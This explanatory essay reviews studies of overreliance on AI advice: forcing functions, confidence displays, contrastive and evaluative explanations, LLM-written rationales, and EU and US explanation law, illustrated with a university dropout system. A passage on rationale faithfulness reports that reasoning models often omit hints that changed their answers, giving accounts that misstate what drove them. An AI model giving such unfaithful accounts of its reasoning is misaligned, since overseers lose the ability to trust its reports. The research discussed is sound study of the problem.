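If people accept advice because it is easy, designers can make accepting it harder. One way to do this is with a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment that many later designs build on.

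They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by its carbohydrate reduction and its similarity in flavour. Some participants saw all of this at once. Three other groups had to do something first:

- **On demand:** they had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
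- **Update:** they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, and could then change it.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, which lasted 30 seconds.

Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

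Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. For a tutor with forty flags, a 30-second wait on each would add 20 minutes. She might open another window while the message runs, or ask the university to switch it off. The on-demand design takes almost no time, but it depends on people choosing to look, and fewer than half did in Chan's loan experiment.

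Extra friction can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, so some people moved from overreliance to underreliance. The update design particularly risks this, because Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites several studies warning of the opposite problem, that people who decide first and then revise may only move closer to the AI's answers, including wrong ones.

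Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions gave more help to people who scored high on Need for Cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A university might therefore see the least improvement from the tutors who were least inclined to check. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers in a loan task with 288 people, but they deliberately left out forcing functions, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

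### Six aids for the same task

Designers can also encourage checking with aids much lighter than a forced wait. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six aids in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. They assigned 18 of the 108 participants to each aid. Each participant answered 20 questions three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the AI's answer and their assigned aid.

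The second step shows that an AI answer without an explanation can do a lot of damage. When the AI was wrong, participants had started with the right answer 203 times, and they changed it to a wrong one 94 of those times. They changed a wrong answer to the right one only 19 times.

| Aid | Made people engage more? | Improved accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels for the AI and the person | Yes | Yes |
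| Chart of the AI's and the person's past performance | Yes | Not significantly |
| Asking people to enter their own confidence | Yes | No |
| Questions from the AI about its suggestion | Not significantly | No |
| Text explanation | Yes | Unclear |
| Visual explanation | No | Unclear |

The effect of the last two on accuracy is unclear because the paper's summary reports an improvement with text explanations, while its detailed results report it with visual ones.

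Confidence levels did best and are among the easiest aids to use. People can read them at a glance, and participants did not rate the system as significantly more complex after using them. With text explanations, the average complexity rating rose from 5.1 to 5.8. Questions from the AI gave people the most information to process and produced no significant gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra effort and scrutiny hurt both performance and trust.

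This fits the cost-benefit account, although groups of 18 are too small to rank the aids reliably. Participants had also already answered each question twice before they saw an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Confidence levels help only if they are accurate. Cau and Spano found that people relied more on the AI and thought less hard when its stated confidence was high. A model with a systematic fault, like the biased one in the *JAMA* study, could report high confidence for the patients it misjudges.

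### Explaining the likely mistake

Even a careful reader may learn little from an explanation that ignores what she was thinking. If she expected a different answer, she will want to know why the AI chose its answer over hers, but most explanations only list the reasons for the AI's choice.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to answer that question without first asking people for their own choice. In their task, people recommend exercise. One model makes the AI's recommendation, and a second predicts what an average person would choose. The program then finds where the two choices differ, and a language model turns the differences into prose. If most people would suggest running for someone with sore knees and the AI suggests swimming, the explanation might compare only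 the strain on the knees and leave out what the two exercises have in common.

The experiment split 628 participants into five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. The other three saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random alternative, or the participant's own first answer, respectively.

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. Both groups made about equally accurate decisions while using the AI. The added skill would help a tutor if the system fails or the university stops paying for it, and should also make the tutor better at noticing errors. But the researchers measured only short-term learning.

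Participants who committed to an answer first, and then saw a contrast with it, were about as accurate and learned about as much as those using this design, but they felt less competent and less in control. This design shifts work from users to the developer, who has to collect enough human decisions to predict what people will think. Good predictions may matter, since people learned less from contrasts with a random alternative, although that difference was only marginally significant.

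A contrastive explanation still supports the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong and the tutor's instinct is right, an explanation that addresses her instinct could be more likely than an ordinary one to make her abandon it.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed removing the recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes his objection to the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the system gives an answer and then argues for it. In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each option and the person draws the conclusion. Instead of a flag, our tutor might see that a student's falling marks and late fee suggest she will leave, but that her record of handing in every assignment suggests she will stay.

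Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a version of this with 290 people. In puzzles that contained misleading clues, participants saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme connected some of them. The AI's outputs were right 70% of the time. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

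Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at how people reached their decisions. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes a person accepts, and $F$ is the share of false themes they accept. $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling real themes from false ones, and a lower $c$ means they accept themes on less evidence.

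For example, suppose two tutors each review 50 students who will leave and 50 who will stay.

| | First tutor | Second tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers called in | 40 | 45 |
| Stayers called in by mistake | 10 | 17 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 78 |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Evidence threshold, $c$ | 0 | −0.4 |

The tutors have almost the same accuracy and are equally good at telling leavers from other students. But the second tutor calls students in on weaker evidence, so she misses fewer leavers and calls in more students who were fine.

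In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's evidence thresholds compared with working alone:

| Design | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People's threshold for accepting a claim fell most when they saw explanations, whereas a safeguard against accepting claims too readily should raise it. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different from anyone else's.

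The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is less certain. The last group's threshold also moved down, about half as far as with a recommendation alone, and the difference between the two shifts is small compared with their margins of error. A lower threshold also isn't always worse. People working alone were very cautious in this task and tended to reject themes, so a slightly lower threshold may have corrected an existing bias.

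Evaluative AI also takes longer. People who saw evidence without a recommendation needed 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. If the same difference applied to forty flags, the tutor would spend about 13 more minutes on them. Users may accept the extra time more readily than a forced wait. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on medical emergencies, suggests that information without a recommendation may leave people with more autonomy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an interactive version that seemed to avoid people's dislike of having a finished decision criticised.

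Hiding the AI's answer has another drawback when the AI is much better than the person. In the word puzzles, the AI was deliberately fallible and the task was about as hard for it as for people. If a dropout system were right 95% of the time and a tutor 65%, hiding its answer could lead her to make more mistakes, however carefully she weighed the evidence.

Someone also has to decide what counts as evidence for each option and how strong it is. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments for and against them, so that people can challenge individual arguments. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test a finished system. A tutor using such a system could dispute the weight it gave to a late fee, but if it had left out the hospital placement, she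 would have to notice the omission herself.

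## Explanations written by language models

A university could use a language model to turn its dropout system's scores, such as "absences: 0.30", into sentences for tutors. Our tutor would then read that the student has missed more classes each week since October and that her marks have fallen with her attendance. This is easier to follow than a score and sounds like something a colleague might say, but it may have little to do with why the system flagged the student.

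### How a rationale differs from a computed explanation

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all run altered records through the model and report what changed. Their results can mislead, but they at least depend on how the model behaves. A language model produces a rationale as it produces any other text, by choosing one likely word or word fragment after another, and nothing in that process measures what led to the answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, points out that a model's recommendation and its reasons come from the same process. The reasons are a plausible account that fits the recommendation but may reveal nothing about how the model works.

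A reasoning trace is text that a language model generates before its answer. The model can draw on the trace when it produces the answer, so the trace can affect the result, although other things can too. Because the model writes from beginning to end, a justification that comes after the answer can't have affected it. In an experiment on students' grades described below, the researchers told the model to state "pass" or "fail" first and then explain, so its explanations were justifications.

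Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the raw trace. A university could also keep its existing dropout model and use a language model only to turn SHAP scores into prose. Martens and colleagues (2025) found that people considered such prose more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. But the prose can't be more faithful than the scores it describes, and the language model may add mistakes.

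### Testing a rationale for faithfulness

To test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful, researchers can ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. A trace that argues for C from the facts of the question alone leaves out the probable reason for the change.

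Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Palod and colleagues cite as evidence that traces can be unfaithful. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but these two wrote some of the explanations that people read in the experiments below.

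In the dropout system, the hint might be an old note in the student's file saying that she "won't last the year". The university could delete the note and run the file again. If the flag disappears, and the original rationale covered only attendance and marks, the rationale was unfaithful. This test only catches influences somebody thought to look for, so rationales that include every planted hint could still omit the influence of the student's postcode.

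*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the reasons a model does give. It asks a language model for the three features that mattered most to a decision, then changes the inputs to measure how much each one actually mattered. A feature is necessary if the decision would change without it, and sufficient if it would produce the decision by itself. In the earlier SHAP example, the student's absences and grades were both necessary for her flag, but neither was sufficient. A rationale that gave her absences as the main reason and treated her grades as minor would sound reasonable but be wrong about the model.

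An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If a model guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes a valid proof, the proof still shows that the answer is correct. So a decision-maker may be satisfied with a good argument that she can check, though the student still needs to know the real reason she was flagged.

### Agreement without better decisions

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for social enterprises and has to screen out weak proposals before reviewing the rest closely. During its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, Lane and colleagues had 228 evaluators judge 48 real proposals. Of them, 72 counted as experts because they worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a rationale.

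The researchers' account of the evaluators' 3,002 decisions has changed as the analysis has developed. The first version, from 2024, reported that people with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented this as a gain in rigour, though rejecting more proposals is an improvement only if those proposals deserve rejection.

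The next version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), compared the quality of the decisions. People given AI advice, with or without rationales, did better than people given none, and the rationales added no further benefit. There were also signs that the rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

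The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to rationales. It reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. People who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down substantially more good proposals.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that a "good" proposal here is one that a panel of four experts would have let through. It also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for people who hadn't seen its advice. So the rationales seem to have done harm more by changing which advice people followed than by raising overall agreement.

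Rejections are plausibly the weak point because someone who turns down a proposal commits no money, will probably never learn what it might have achieved, and can use the rationale as a ready-made reason. A tutor who reads "no cause for concern" is in much the same position, since she can point to the written explanation if she does nothing.

The finding that rationales did not improve quality is firmer than the finding of harm, because it appears in both later versions. The benchmark is also only expert opinion, and experts can be wrong about which ideas will work. Banal-Estañol (2025), in *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?*, registered a trial that should help with this. The plan was to show 149 assessors either neutral bullet points or persuasive text about funding proposals, and to compare some of their scores with what the funded projects later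 achieved.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations are harmful only when they are persuasive. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

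Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the prose became more persuasive. Reliance on the AI did differ, but not in the way they had predicted. Only the neutral explanations clearly made people follow the AI more often than they did when shown the prediction alone. The persuasive explanations had a borderline effect, and the extreme ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

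An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy stayed flat because much of the extra agreement came in cases where the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the right answer after every case. Asking the supplier for a neutral tone would not solve our tutor's problem, because an ordinary, even-handed paragraph was enough to make people agree more.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

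Rationales do sometimes help. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which they helped in some cases but not in others. The first used visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape is missing from a grid. Each of 27 students answered a puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either prose from a language model or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each step.

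| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Cohen and colleagues found that the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. They named the first version of their paper after this "persuasion paradox". Their other results show why they dropped that title when they revised the paper.

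The researchers next gave ten harder puzzles to 100 students and ten law school admission questions to 80 others, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on six of the ten in each task, so anyone who always copied it would score 60%. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| What people saw | Accuracy, puzzles | Accuracy, law school questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – |
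| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | – |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

In the puzzles, nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. In the law school questions, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, to well above the AI's own score. They also raised error recovery, the rate at which people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong, from 27.5% to 47.5%. With the same kind of explanation, error recovery in the puzzles was only 16.2%.

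Twenty people faced four wrong answers each, so 47.5% is 38 recoveries out of 80 and 27.5% is 22. The difference is large, but it comes from a small group of science and engineering students, and the experiment needs repeating. The result also seems at odds with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations of questions from the same exam made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Because nobody answered the law school questions without AI, we don't know how much of the 72.5% people could have achieved alone.

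The two tasks differ in how easily a reader can compare an explanation with the problem. A law school question is a short passage of argument, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with a sentence in the passage. To check an explanation of a puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes and positions. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse. In a trial before the first experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of 16 puzzles, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

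Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions, some with explanations from a language model. The article reports that adding explanations to a prediction might do more harm than good in some situations.

The first version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues also concluded that people's ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to how well they will perform. Confidence was a poor guide in the 27-person experiment. But in the larger experiments, people were most accurate with the format they trusted most, which was probabilities for the puzzles and the language model's explanations for the law school questions.

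### Showing probabilities instead

A probability is much shorter than a rationale. The reader sees that the model gives a 45% probability to the missing shape being a triangle, 40% to a square and the rest to other shapes, instead of reading an argument for the triangle. This shows the reader that the model nearly chose the square.

In the puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than twice the rate among people who read explanations. The differences were not statistically significant, so the revised paper describes this as a pattern worth following up.

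The AI's probabilities can also be used to choose between its answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next one, and the person's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities. The calculation used answers that people had already given, so this method still needs a test with new participants.

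Like the confidence levels in the previous section, probabilities help only if they are accurate. If a dropout system gives a hundred students an 80% chance of dropping out, about 80 of them should leave. In the law school questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. A university can check its system's probabilities against its own records before showing them to tutors, which would take far less time than checking the faithfulness of a thousand written explanations.

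But a probability gives the tutor no reasoning to evaluate. When she sees a flag at 55%, she knows to look harder but not where, and the student can hardly appeal without any reasons to dispute.

### Reasoning traces, justifications and both sides of the argument

Palod and colleagues directly compared traces with justifications in an experiment where people judged a language model's answers to science and maths problems. According to the abstract, both persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and only arguments for and against an answer help people tell whether it is correct. The results in the paper's tables are more complicated.

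In the table below, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column is $d'$, the previous section's measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart, calculated here from the first two columns.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
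| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.4 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

According to the paper's introduction, traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in the table, false trust is highest for the people who saw no explanation. They were close to guessing, so nearly half of what they accepted was wrong.

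The full trace also did better than the abstract suggests. People who read it accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They therefore judged the answers better than that group did, and were as accurate as people who read arguments on both sides.

The choice between the two best formats depends on which mistake does more harm. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which would suit a doctor deciding whether to operate, but they rejected fewer right answers when they saw the full trace. Each group had only 25 people, and the main text gives no significance tests, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

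Traces seem to have helped people partly because muddled reasoning served as a warning that the answer might be wrong. When people said that a trace had not helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. When they said it had helped, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. When people found a justification unhelpful, they judged only 50% correctly. A second model had written the justifications to defend the answer, so they may have been just as clear when the answer was wrong.

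### When prose helps

If a rationale helps because people can follow its steps, the layout of those steps should matter. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for the faulty step. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from a supplied text, so readers had what they needed to check the work.

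| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in a sound solution | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

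People were best at finding the error when the explanation was written as plain steps, and they nearly always found it. Most people preferred a plan followed by a solution, but about four in ten readers missed the error in that format. People most often chose smaller questions as the format that made an error easiest to locate, but they also most often saw errors that weren't there in that format.

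Each person checked only one solution in each format, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three people. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some faulty, and could have spotted the error by comparing them, which a tutor with only one rationale can't do. The high success rate is therefore probably the best readers could achieve, but it does show that people can catch a language model's mistakes when each step is short and they can see the relevant facts.

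The MIT Solve results fit this. In the first version, rationales made no difference to how often evaluators followed advice based on objective criteria, which they could check against the proposal. For subjective criteria, which were harder to check, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. This held for both experts and non-experts. In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on advice to reject a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. Some of them may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

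An explanation can help readers judge an answer to a problem they can't solve themselves, because checking someone else's working is often easier than producing it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a full trace. People who said they knew the answer at once did best without an explanation, judging 80.0% correctly, compared with 63.6% with the trace, though few cases fell into this group.

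In most of our tutor's work, explanations are harder to check than in a maths problem. No chain of steps proves that a student will leave, so nobody can check the most important part of a rationale, the inference from her record to her future. The tutor can still check the facts behind that inference. The register will show whether "she has missed 12 classes since October", but there is nowhere to look up whether "she appears to be losing motivation".

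A university could therefore require every sentence in a rationale to cite an entry in the student's record, and delete the sentences that can't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when they also saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

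## Who must judge: legal duties and the argument that explanations shift the burden

The tutor and the student can make the university check its explanations against the record only if the law gives them a way to do so. Under the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties for companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, but most of the relevant ones don't apply until December 2027 or later. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit.

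All of these laws impose duties on institutions. Critics argue that explanations still leave their readers to find errors, so it matters what each law requires and of whom.

### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them. Where Article 22 applies, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

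A tutor who considers each flag before acting seems to fall outside Article 22, because the computer hasn't decided alone. An institution might therefore avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. The EU's highest court made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

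SCHUFA concerned a credit agency and its clients, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a university and its own staff. If it does apply, a tutor who follows 97 flags in 100 may well be drawing strongly on them. Calling a student in for a meeting is probably too minor for the ruling to cover, but withdrawing her bursary might be serious enough.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

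### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy.

CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company argued that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret. The company had sent her a score and told her it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score suggested her credit standing was very good, so it could not explain why the operator had turned her down.

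An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a year of other scores from the same calculation so that she could check the explanation.

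The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The judges held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. It can't use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse.

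It need not disclose the full algorithm, and a complex formula or detailed list of every step would not be enough by itself, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account that doesn't match the real assessment breaks the law. The company must also explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one that led to her being refused. But the ruling doesn't settle which counterfactuals must be reported, so a company could still choose convenient ones, as Huang and Grote warn.

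A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of the right of access was therefore invalid in these cases. The authority or court does some of the checking, and it can see more than CK can and compel the company to cooperate.

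CK still had to start the process and keep it going, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after she won in Austria, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, job applications and exam performance. A dropout system that only prompts a meeting may not be on the list.

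Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, and help the deployer interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The experiments on skimming and overreliance give little reason to think awareness alone will be enough.

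Deployers have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it runs, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and report the problem. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 sets no limit on how many cases one person can oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

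Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a listed system's output, even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

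This right covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, but it applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and Article 86 doesn't let anyone contest the decision. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

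| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain automated decisions and let people contest them (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Applies |
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form |
| Supply instructions and design for oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Providers | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
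| Assign overseers, monitor the system and inform people (Article 26) | Deployers | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | Start date has passed, but its effect is uncertain |

The postponed duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. If a lender's system is already on the market when the rules begin, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

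How Article 86 will apply is uncertain. It kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, which Austria's social affairs ministry had announced in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual*, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover Article 86. Until courts or regulators settle this, someone in the EU who wants a lender to explain an automated refusal has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR.

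### Credit notices in the United States

American law is narrower and easier for an applicant to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give them an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

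The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to give its actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan (its example is "age of automobile"). But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The lender also has some choice over which reasons to name. In a points system, the commentary allows it to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose that an applicant scores 10 points for income and 5 for length of credit history:

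| | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 (8 higher) | 20 (10 higher) |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 11 (6 higher) | 17 (12 higher) |

The applicant falls furthest behind on income when compared with people who narrowly passed, and on credit history when compared with everyone. Both reasons accurately describe the scoring system and the lender may give either one, although they would lead the applicant to do different things.

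The notice is most useful when combined with a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a lender that used a credit report to say which agency supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. The applicant has to spot the mistakes, but the agency has to investigate them, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

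### The argument premise by premise

The case against relying on explanations can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution adopts an AI system without fully testing it.
2. It passes on an explanation with each output.
3. It expects the recipient to find the system's errors.
4. The recipient lacks the time, data, skill or power to do so.
5. Therefore, errors that the institution could have found remain, and responsibility for them appears to lie with the recipient.

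Several researchers developed parts of this argument, including Edwards and Veale, who warned about the burden on the people whom decisions are about. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticised the broader ideal that people can hold a system to account by seeing inside it. That ideal assumes that people can interpret what they see and have the power to change it. Openness may achieve little if that assumption is wrong.

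*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame can reach the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame even though their control panel had misled them.

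*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, because agencies and suppliers can point to the human in charge.

The premise about testing isn't true of every institution. A university, for example, may have tracked hundreds of earlier flags before letting tutors use the system. But a deployer could meet every duty in Article 26 without first testing the system on its own cases.

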